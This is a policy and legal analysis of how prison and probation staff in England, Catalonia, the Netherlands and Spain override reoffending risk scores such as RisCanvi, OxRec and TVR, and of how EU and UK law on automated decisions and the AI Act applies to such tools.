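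Staff changes can also lower the AUC for all reoffending while identifying more of the people who will commit grave offences. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 people in the first example will commit a grave offence, and that the tool has rated 3 of them high and 2 low. Staff then move 145 people up, including one of those 2. The AUC for all reoffending might fall from 0.68 to 0.63, but the AUC for grave offences would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. Many managers would gladly accept 144 unnecessary increases in supervision to identify one more person who will commit a grave offence.

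When staff correctly give a high rating to someone the score rated low, the service should first ask how likely this was to happen by luck. If staff picked 145 of the 600 low-risk people at random, they would include at least one of the 2 grave reoffenders about 42 per cent of the time, so a service learns very little about its officers' judgement from one such success. Only very large samples can settle the matter. The English sample, with 5,713 grave reoffenders, shows no sign that staff ratings have an advantage overall. They could still have one among people whom staff rated high and the score rated low, but Moore gives no separate figures for that group.

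Banning overrides would not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might instead manipulate the assessment answers, or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than their level requires. They recommend using overrides sparingly and cite developers' advice to keep them below 10 per cent of assessments, or even 2 to 3 per cent. Such limits restrict the harm overrides can do but do not make the remaining ones more accurate.

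### A study that could answer the question

HMPPS could start with its existing records. Among people with the same computed score, researchers would compare the later convictions of those whom staff rated higher and those whom staff rated lower. If the higher-rated people committed more serious offences, the staff ratings would be adding predictive information that the score lacks. The analysis should separate upward changes from downward ones, and changes that follow a blanket policy from those based on an officer's own judgement.

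A new study could ask officers to record their own risk level before seeing the score, then the final level and the reason for any change. The service would keep all the assessment answers so that researchers could recalculate scores if the software turned out to be faulty, as it was in the Netherlands. For a random sample of cases, a second assessor would answer the questions again without knowing the first assessor's conclusion. Large differences between the two assessments near the cut-offs would suggest that staff had adjusted their answers to change the score, which an analysis of recorded overrides would miss.

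The service could use a lottery in borderline cases to separate how well officers predict risk from the effect of supervision. When an officer asked to raise a person's supervision level, researchers would record the request and decide at random whether the person got the extra supervision. They could then check whether the officer had been right about the risk among those who did not get it. The lottery would have to exclude the most serious cases, because no service could leave supervision to chance when there was a specific threat to someone. For those cases, researchers could compare officers who often raise levels with colleagues who seldom do, provided the office assigns cases more or less at random.

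For ordinary reoffending, it is feasible to study enough people. A study needs about 1,100 people in each group to distinguish reliably between reoffending rates of 20 and 25 per cent. Dutch officers departed from the OxRec about 9,600 times a year while they were using it. In Catalonia, where staff change between 1 and 5 per cent of results according to the official account, it would take between eighteen months and eight years to collect enough overrides, and another two years to see who reoffended.

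## Fear of blame and cautious risk levels

In the North American studies, staff raised far more risk levels than they lowered, and the increases mostly made the levels less accurate. Fear of blame is an obvious explanation. Martínez Cristóbal argues that the same fear also makes staff leave the score unchanged, and simple arithmetic shows how both can happen.

### How blame moves the threshold

Suppose a man has a probability p of committing a serious offence, and an officer has to decide whether to treat him as high risk. Let c1 be the cost of a needless restriction and c2 the cost of a missed offence. If she restricts him, the restriction is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c1. If she does not, the expected cost is p × c2. Restricting him is the better choice when

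p > c1/(c1 + c2)

This assumes that the restriction would prevent the offence, which overstates how effective restrictions are. If a missed offence is four times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold for imposing one is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, risk of an offence.

Now suppose that a missed offence would also bring the officer an inquiry, her name in the newspapers and perhaps the loss of her job, so that she counts it as 19 times as bad as needlessly treating a man as high risk. Her threshold for treating someone as high risk falls to 1/20, or 5 per cent. If she has 100 men on her caseload who each have a 10 per cent risk, she will treat all of them as high risk, 90 of them needlessly. If each needless case counts as 1, the total harm by her reckoning is 90, compared with 190 if she treated none of them as high risk. Her choice is sensible for her but worse for the service,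 which counts a missed offence as only 4 and so puts the harm at 90 instead of 40.

The officer could arrive at the same threshold without fear of headlines, because it is the prisoner who loses his weekend at home. If she gives the harm of a needless restriction only a fifth of its full weight, her threshold for imposing one is a risk of just under 5 per cent, even when she gives a missed offence no more weight than the service does.

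A low threshold does not by itself show defensive practice, however. In HMPPS's formula for serious reoffending, "high" starts at 3 per cent, which would be the right threshold if a missed offence were about 32 times as bad as a needless high rating. That ratio is plausible for rape or murder. The 60 per cent cut-off for violence of all kinds would be right only if a missed offence were less bad than a needless high rating, so HMPPS presumably did not derive its cut-offs this way. An officer's caution becomes defensive when she bases her threshold on the consequences for herself rather than for the prisoner and his possible victims.

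A risk score can change how much blame an officer expects. Suppose she privately puts a man's risk at 30 per cent. If the tool rates him low and she accepts that, people will mostly blame the tool for a missed offence, so the offence might count as only 1 for her. Her threshold for rating him high is then 50 per cent, and she leaves him at low. If the tool rates him high and she lowers the level, she takes all the blame for a missed offence, which counts as 19. Her threshold is then 5 per cent, and she leaves him at high. She agrees with the tool both times with the same opinion of the man, and in the first case expecting less blame has made her more lenient than the service would want.

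Fear of blame can therefore push risk levels up or keep them where the tool put them, depending largely on whether staff can defend a decision by pointing to the score. That defence should work better in Catalonia, where the tool produces the official level, than in England and Wales, where staff set the RoSH rating themselves.

### Caution and underestimation in England and Wales

*Risk Analysis and the New Practitioner*, an article on the introduction of OASys, argues that English probation officers used to answer partly to the people they supervised and now answer mainly to the public, as taxpayers and as potential victims. It also argues that audit has replaced trust and that officers are losing the habit of suspending judgement. Such officers have less reason to worry about imposing a needless restriction, because the people they answer to will not complain about it. The article, which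 draws on a small pilot study and other scholars' work, makes this pressure towards caution plausible but does not measure whether risk levels rose.

Probation training tries to relieve this pressure by distinguishing defensive decisions from defensible ones. The distinction is associated with the criminologist Hazel Kemshall. A decision is defensible if the officer collected the relevant information, used a reliable method, followed policy and recorded her reasons, so that competent colleagues would stand by it even after a terrible outcome. HMPPS's requirement for a written rationale fits this idea. If reviewers judge the reasoning rather than the outcome, a careful officer has less to fear from a missed offence, and her threshold should move back towards the service's.

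HMPPS asks officers to give reasons for both medium and high risk ratings. In practice, however, formal reviews follow serious offences, and nobody holds an inquiry when a man rated high risk goes two years without offending. Officers may therefore learn that a medium rating needs better reasons than a high one.

If notorious offences frighten staff, ratings should rise afterwards by more than changes in the caseload can explain. Moore's figures for 2005 to 2008 allow a rough check. In 2006, HM Inspectorate of Probation published critical reviews of the supervision of the men who had murdered John Monckton and Naomi Bryant. Over the whole period, the share of high and very high ratings rose only about 0.6 percentage points more than Moore's statistical model predicted from the caseload. But the model used the assessors' own answers about violence and weapons, and nervous assessors may also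 record more violence and weapons, which could hide part of a rise caused by fear. Moore also did not set out to test the effect of the two cases, so the result is weak evidence against a large jump.

The inspectorate has also found staff underestimating risk. In January 2023 it published reviews of the murders committed by Damien Bendall and Jordan McSweeney, both of whom were under probation supervision, and concluded that staff should have rated each man high risk instead of medium. Experienced inspectors based these findings on case files, but the reviews don't show how often staff underestimate risk, because inspectors examining a case after a murder are unlikely to conclude that the rating was too high.

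In Moore's follow-up, which does not have that problem, staff missed most of the people who later committed a grave offence and gave high ratings to many who committed none. These errors occur together when ratings distinguish poorly between dangerous people and others. If fear leads staff using such ratings to rate more people high, they will identify a few more dangerous people but also wrongly rate many more people as high risk.

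Besides blame, workload also puts pressure on the rating. A high level means more contact and more work for the supervising officer, which gives a short-staffed office a reason to keep levels down.

### After a team lowers a RisCanvi level

When a Catalan prison team lowers a prisoner's risk level, prosecutors may still cite the original score. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 report in the newspaper Público by the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia, *Un algoritmo dificulta la reinserción de los presos vulnerables en Catalunya*. By their account, it describes multiple cases in which RisCanvi computed a high score, the team lowered it and gave reasons, and prosecutors then quoted the tool's score in parole proceedings to oppose release. In Singh and Castillo's view, RisCanvi was never intended for this use. They do not say how many cases there were, so the report is evidence that prosecutors do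 this, but not that it is common.

One judge interviewed by Alemán Aróstegui assumed that a team that recommends leave but keeps the risk level high still takes the risk seriously. If the team lowers the level to avoid that impression, a prosecutor may quote the old score and attack the team's written reasons. Lowering the level therefore takes more work than keeping it, exposes the staff who sign the decision to criticism, and may not help the prisoner. A team could respond by adjusting the answers before the software calculates a score, since that leaves no higher score to quote.

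A prosecutor may reasonably quote the original score. More than half of the people released in 2019 whom RisCanvi had rated high risk returned to prison, and much of the North American evidence suggests that changes by staff make risk levels less accurate. But the few downward changes in the US federal study did better, and a court can weigh the disagreement properly only if it also hears why the team departed from the score.

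Prosecutors might oppose release just as often without RisCanvi. El Món's *Aquests són els motius del bloqueig sistemàtic de la fiscalia* (2026) reports on a Pompeu Fabra University study according to which Catalan prosecutors obstruct moves to the open regime and focus more on risk and punishment than on reintegration. If that is right, they may be using the score to justify a position they would have taken anyway.

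In March 2024 a prisoner killed a woman who worked in a Catalan prison, and this is the recent background to Catalan staff's fear of blame. In *Riscanvi i responsabilitats* (2024), the prison staff's union CCOO complained that nobody in charge had resigned or been dismissed, and devoted a section to "the RisCanvi problem". The statement comes from one party in a bitter dispute and contains no data on risk levels, but staff who read it could see that after a killing, people argue about both the tool and who was responsible.

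Some evidence suggests that staff are more cautious than the tool. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, Singh's co-author, writes in a research profile that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Singh and Castillo also cite the Catalan experiment by Portela and colleagues as evidence that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Fear of blame cannot fully explain this caution, because nobody in the experiment could be blamed. Professionals may have brought the habit from work, but the laypeople could not have. Staff who are stricter than RisCanvi are also not necessarily too strict, since it failed to flag many of the people who returned to prison.

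Singh and Castillo would build leniency into the calculation by giving each prisoner the lowest of several scores. They defend this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, because an overestimate harms the individual. They accept that the method misses more reoffenders than other ways of settling disagreements between formulas. But it would leave staff with fewer levels to lower by hand, a decision that exposes them to blame.

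### Spain's table for prison leave

In most of Spain, caution is part of the tool itself. The central administration runs all the prisons outside Catalonia and the Basque Country, and its staff use a risk table known as the TVR when a prisoner applies for leave of a few days. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* traces it to 1993, when two beekeepers found the bodies of three murdered girls from Alcàsser. One of the perpetrators had escaped the year before while on leave from prison. The Ministry of Justice commissioned the psychologist Miguel Clemente to develop a way of predicting which prisoners would misuse their leave. (Civio reports that RisCanvi also followed a public panic, over two notorious rapists.)

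Clemente told Civio that he would have centred the risk range on 50 out of 100. The administration drew the line at 35, he said, to keep more prisoners inside and "avoid problems", even if this harmed their rehabilitation. When he objected, officials told him that it was not up to him. This is one man's first-hand recollection after three decades, but it is the most direct account of defensive practice in this evidence. It concerns an institution protecting itself, whereas the threshold rule above described an individual officer.

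The weights remained out of public view until Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024), in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR*, printed the whole formula, which they had found in an undated report held by a few libraries. Staff choose a level for each of ten factors, such as foreign nationality, drug use, earlier escapes and distance from the prison. The software adds up the ten weights, subtracts 3.238 to get x, and computes

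score = 1,000 × e^x/(1 + e^x)

A conversion table then turns the score into a percentage and a risk level. The table below applies the published weights to a few imaginary prisoners, starting with a Spaniard who has the most favourable answer on every factor.

| Prisoner | Score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniard, best answer on everything | 884 | 5% | Very low |
| Same, but no leave in the past two years | 919 | 15% | Low |
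| Same, and an earlier conviction | 935 | 30% | Normal |
| Same, and going more than 400 km away | 952 | 50% | High |
| Foreigner with no ties or guarantor in Spain, best answer on everything else | 999 | 100% | Maximum |

The man in the fourth row is high risk because he has an earlier conviction, has not had leave recently and has family far away. He cannot change any of this by behaving well. The foreigner reaches the maximum on one factor alone, although only 83 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the original study were from outside the European Union and had no links to Spain.

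The percentages are not probabilities. The lowest possible score is 884 out of 1,000, which the conversion table relabels as 5 per cent. A third of the prisoners in the study had absconded, a third had gone on leave and returned, and the rest had not been on leave, so absconders made up half of those who had been on leave. Such a sample can help identify which factors matter, but the formula cannot give a prisoner's real chance of absconding unless someone corrects it for the actual rate of absconding. A judge who reads "50 per cent" as an even chance makes a serious mistake, and the threshold rule is of no use with these numbers.

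Fanega and colleagues also ran all 6,144 possible combinations of answers and found that 99.4 per cent lead to a level of high or above. As in the simulation of the Dutch OxRec, this figure counts combinations rather than people, and ordinary prisoners may cluster in the few that lead to a lower level, but it does show that it takes little to be rated high.

### What room the TVR leaves

Prison treatment boards can depart from the TVR, but they must include it in their report to the court and give special reasons if they contradict it. The administration told Civio that the TVR is just another tool and that the team's full study of the prisoner is what counts. María Yela, a prison psychologist since 1982, said that boards depart from it in both directions. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who speaks at board meetings but has no vote, said staff often use it to give a "slightly scientific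 whitewash" to a decision they have already made. She said that if the board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready for leave, it does not mention the TVR and writes a fuller report about his host and his habits.

According to Gordaliza, the score hardly influences the board but helps it defend a refusal. That would be defensive practice without automation bias. The two accounts come from interviews, and nobody can check them against an override rate, because the Ministry of the Interior told Civio that it could not extract statistics from the TVR.

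Civio's journalists searched a public database for rulings from 2024 that mentioned the TVR and found 250 by provincial courts, which decide on appeals about leave. The courts relied on the result in 206 of them, and in 169 they refused leave because the level was between high and maximum. In at least 37 rulings, judges used the TVR to go against the prison treatment board's recommendation. Some judges refused leave even at a "normal" level, calling the risk unacceptable, which lowered the threshold further than the administration had.

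These figures are measured, but they cannot show how often judges follow the TVR, because a judge who ignored it probably did not mention it, and a search for its name would miss that ruling. Judges can disagree with the TVR. The provincial court in Madrid granted leave to a prisoner whom Civio calls Borja, despite his bad TVR result, because he had served enough of his sentence, had no record of misconduct and took part in the prison's activities.

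Judges may also count the same fact twice, much as American officers did in their overrides. The lawyer Daniel Amelang told Civio that rulings cite both a prisoner's foreign nationality and his high TVR level as separate reasons for refusing leave, although the level is high because he is foreign. Prisoners have difficulty pointing this out because, according to Amelang, their lawyers see the board's report only when the case reaches the provincial court.

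The TVR was still in use and had not been updated in June 2026, when Julià-Pijoan criticised it in *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse*. Its caution is self-reinforcing because it gives prisoners extra points for not having had leave, and those who are refused leave keep those points. Fanega and colleagues cite research by Elena Larrauri in which the chance of early release was 56.5 per cent for prisoners who had obtained leave and 10 per cent for those who had not. Boards presumably give leave to the prisoners they would release early anyway, so leave itself accounts for only part of the gap, but a refusal can still reduce a prisoner's chance of early release.

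Refusing gradual release may also harm the public. Alemán Aróstegui cites a 2019 study by Catalonia's centre for legal studies, in which people who left prison in stages reoffended less than those who served the whole sentence under the ordinary regime. Selection must again explain some of the difference. But if gradual release helps at all, refusing it delays part of the risk until after the sentence ends, when no officer has to approve the person's release. Catalonia's prison administration adopted a special procedure in 2019 for releasing people with a high risk of violent reoffending, because some of them were going straight from a closed prison to complete freedom.

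## What the law asks of the person who signs off a score

European data protection law restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. A prison or probation service can avoid most of these restrictions if a member of staff makes the final decision. Lawyers disagree about how much that person has to do.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

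Most prison and probation work comes under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. It covers authorities that use personal data to prevent or prosecute crime or to carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. The person's consent does not lift the ban, which is sensible because a prisoner hoping for parole is hardly free to refuse. The GDPR may still apply to a charity or company that helps supervise people, if national law has not given it official powers.

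Both articles protect the person the decision is about. If RisCanvi wrongly rates a man low risk and he gets leave, he has no reason to complain, and anyone he attacks has no claim under either article. Most of RisCanvi's errors about reoffending are of this kind.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to exclude any tool whose results staff can change. Law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the article "has a big hole" for systems like RisCanvi, because the administration takes the result into account but does not have to follow it. He said this before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in December 2023.

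### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

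Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role".

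The judges wanted to prevent a loophole in which only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the weights. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

### Does 95 per cent agreement meet the test?

Catalan officials say RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision in at least 95 per cent of cases, which sounds much like "almost all cases". Judges also face a similar gap in explanation, because the staff who give them a risk level do not know the weights behind it. The judgment concerns the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Directive uses nearly the same words, so a court would probably interpret them the same way.

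However, the 95 per cent figure compares the tool's risk level with the level on file, whereas the German finding compared low scores with refused loans. The Catalan equivalent would be the share of high-risk prisoners who are refused leave. Most of the Catalan staff interviewed said they could still recommend leave for these prisoners.

The figure is also a poor measure of how often staff accept unfavourable results. In the first section's example, the tool rated 93 of 1,000 assessments high risk. If staff changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, they would still agree with the tool 95 per cent of the time. They would have rejected more than half of the tool's high ratings if all 50 changes lowered a high rating, but none if all 50 raised a low one.

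The Catalan government could also argue, less convincingly, that people do much of the assessment, since staff have to judge, for example, whether a man's drinking amounts to a problem. But the GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, and the software still turns the answers into a risk level by itself. A better argument is that staff may agree with the level because they have read the same evidence, without using the score. However, the CJEU relied on what usually happened after a low score and did not examine each bank employee's reasoning.

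The agreement rate alone therefore does not show that RisCanvi makes automated decisions. A prisoner's lawyer would do better to ask for refusal rates at each risk level. Spain's TVR may be easier to challenge, because courts have often cited a high TVR level as the ground for refusing leave.

Even if a court decided that a tool's result was an automated decision, the service could keep using the tool if a law authorised it and provided suitable safeguards. For the GDPR, the CJEU lists as safeguards appropriate statistical methods, measures to minimise errors, and the person's right to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Dutch probation would have had trouble showing that it minimised errors while its software was using the wrong OxRec formulas.

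### The British test

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, with safeguards such as the right to contest them and tighter limits on the use of sensitive data.

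A RoSH rating should normally pass this test, because the assessor sets it by judgement and gives reasons. She would have a weaker case if she had simply copied the score's label.

The rule for allocating cases in England and Wales is more doubtful. Once a man's score reaches the cut-off for the higher-risk team, nobody decides whether he in particular belongs there. HMPPS could reply that a change of team does not affect him seriously enough to count. That reply is not very convincing if the change brings much closer supervision.

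### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* defines law enforcement to include carrying out criminal penalties, so prisons and probation are not exempt merely because they are not the police.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

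- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They are meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those risks should include risks to the safety of potential victims, whom the rules on automated decisions leave out.

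An officer could have all these abilities and still accept every score. Article 14 sets no minimum override rate and does not require her to write down her own view first. It requires two people to verify the results of certain biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, but does not require this for reoffending scores.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This matters in prisons, where staff may accept a score because they have no time to question it. A separate article of the Act, though, requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Catalan prison administration had RisCanvi built for its own use, so it may well be both provider and user, in which case it could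 hardly blame an outside supplier for poor oversight.

The EU weakened a related duty in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support the development of that knowledge but, under the new wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), need not guarantee any particular level.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to reoffending tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If RisCanvi counts as AI and its design does not change significantly, Catalonia therefore has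 until 2030. A service planning a major redesign has a reason to finish it before December 2027.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited certain systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Dutch lawyers and researchers Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) write in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that using the OxRec without human intervention would fall under this ban. If they are right, the tool is already lawful only when an officer exercises judgement, years before the Act's detailed oversight duties apply.

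### Is a reoffending formula AI?

All of this depends on whether the tool is an AI system. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security decided that the OxRec is one and that the three tools for sexual offending are not. Bijlsma and colleagues concluded in the July 2026 issue of the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* that the Inspectorate was too confident in that decision.

The Act's definition requires a system to "infer" from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction. This must mean more than basic data processing, because otherwise a pocket calculator would qualify. The Inspectorate reasoned that the OxRec meets the requirement because its developers used data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners, including whether and when they reoffended, to work out how each factor relates to reoffending. Machine-learning systems often learn similarly. The OxRec does not keep learning while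 officers use it, but the definition does not require it to.

OxRec's fixed structure is a reason not to call it machine learning, though not a decisive one. People decided in advance which factors it would use and how they would fit together, and the statistical method only estimated the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, say, young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. But naive Bayes, a method used in many spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning.

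The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading, but they are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that on this reading the Act could become a law on statistics, covering ordinary methods in education, finance and medicine. On a narrow reading, people would lose the Act's protection against scores that can affect their liberty. Bijlsma and colleagues offer no solution and expect the CJEU to settle the question.

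They are also unconvinced by the Inspectorate's reason for excluding the tools for sexual offending, that people devised the scoring rules. The exception for such rules seems to be meant for simple software, such as a database that finds all customers who bought a certain product, but these three tools rest on statistical research too. Some risk tools can also be filled in on paper, in which case they are not machine-based and cannot be AI systems.

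Under the Inspectorate's reasoning, the formula that RisCanvi uses in Catalonia to screen for prison violence would probably not count as AI, because experts chose its weights. If the justice department replaced them with weights estimated from prisoners' records, the formula would probably predict better but, oddly, would come under the stricter law. The rules on automated decisions avoid this problem because they apply whether or not the software is AI.

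### Guidance for prisons and probation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5*, adopted on 9 October 2024, also avoids most of the argument about definitions because it covers AI "and related digital technologies". It is addressed to the organisation's 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, but does not bind them. According to the Council of Europe's *AI in prisons and probation*, services should use these technologies legitimately and proportionately, and only if they contribute to rehabilitation. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025) counts 30 principles and stresses that AI should support human judgement and contact, not replace them.

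A tool could predict violence well and still fail the rehabilitation condition if staff used its scores only to refuse leave.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, in their July 2026 paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, want the service in England and Wales to publish an AI checklist that draws on the recommendation and is adapted from one police chiefs issued in 2025. Managers would have to complete the checklist before adopting a system and keep it up to date, and could use it to withdraw a system that caused harm.

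The paper warns that staff may feel pressure to conform to a system's advice, particularly in high-risk cases, where departing from it could expose them to criticism. It also finds that the rules are underdeveloped on whether the practitioner, the organisation or the developer would be responsible for a harmful decision. These warnings come mostly from research in other public services, so they are reasons for caution but do not show how probation officers behave.

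The proposed checklist may also omit risk scores, which it most needs to cover. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues do not regard OASys as AI, so a checklist limited to AI could cover a note-taking tool but not the scores that influence how closely the service supervises people. It would be more useful if it covered every tool that produces a risk score.

### Checks on the people who sign

Laws and guidance leave services considerable freedom in how they ensure that human involvement is meaningful. The table compares four possible checks. It includes US federal probation because overrides there are the best documented.

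| Check | England and Wales | Catalonia | Netherlands | US federal probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Yes, for the RoSH rating | Headquarters expects them for a changed level | Yes, for departing from the OxRec | Yes, for discretionary overrides |
| Second person | Not for the rating, but a manager approves some allocations | A validator closes every assessment | A colleague's review or two-person rule during the OxRec pause | A supervisor approves every override |
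| Published override rate | No national figure known | Officials' remarks to journalists, without counts | Officers departed from the OxRec in 22% of cases in 2023–24 | 10.6% of people in 2012–17 |
| Comparison with outcomes | Old staff ratings, but not overrides | The tool's predictions, but not staff changes | None known for officers' departures | Yes, by type of override |

Written reasons can expose double counting, as they did in the American study. A service could ask staff to give their reasons in a sentence or two whenever a case is close to a cut-off, whether or not they accept the risk level, so that agreeing is not easier than disagreeing.

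Countersignatures did not stop needless exemptions in England or inaccurate increases in the United States. American supervisors may have blocked worse increases, though, since the figures do not include refused requests. A Catalan validator who rates the factors alone does not really give a second opinion.

Publishing override rates would be easy for any service that stores both the risk level the tool calculates and the level staff assign. But a court would need more than a single percentage to apply the SCHUFA test. It would need to know how often staff lower a high level and how often a high level leads to a refusal.

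Keeping better records can create work for others. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used AI to write witness statements. This saved officers time but made more work for disclosure staff and prosecutors, who had to disclose every version. If a probation service stored an officer's first judgement as well as her final one, defence lawyers might ask for both. That would add work, but a short note of a risk level should be much easier to disclose than several drafts of a statement.

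Of these checks, only comparing the changes staff make to scores with later offences can show whether the changes were right. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they come into use, and the Commission has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template covers only the software's accuracy, services could comply without finding out whether human oversight works. Green would want evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts a tool.
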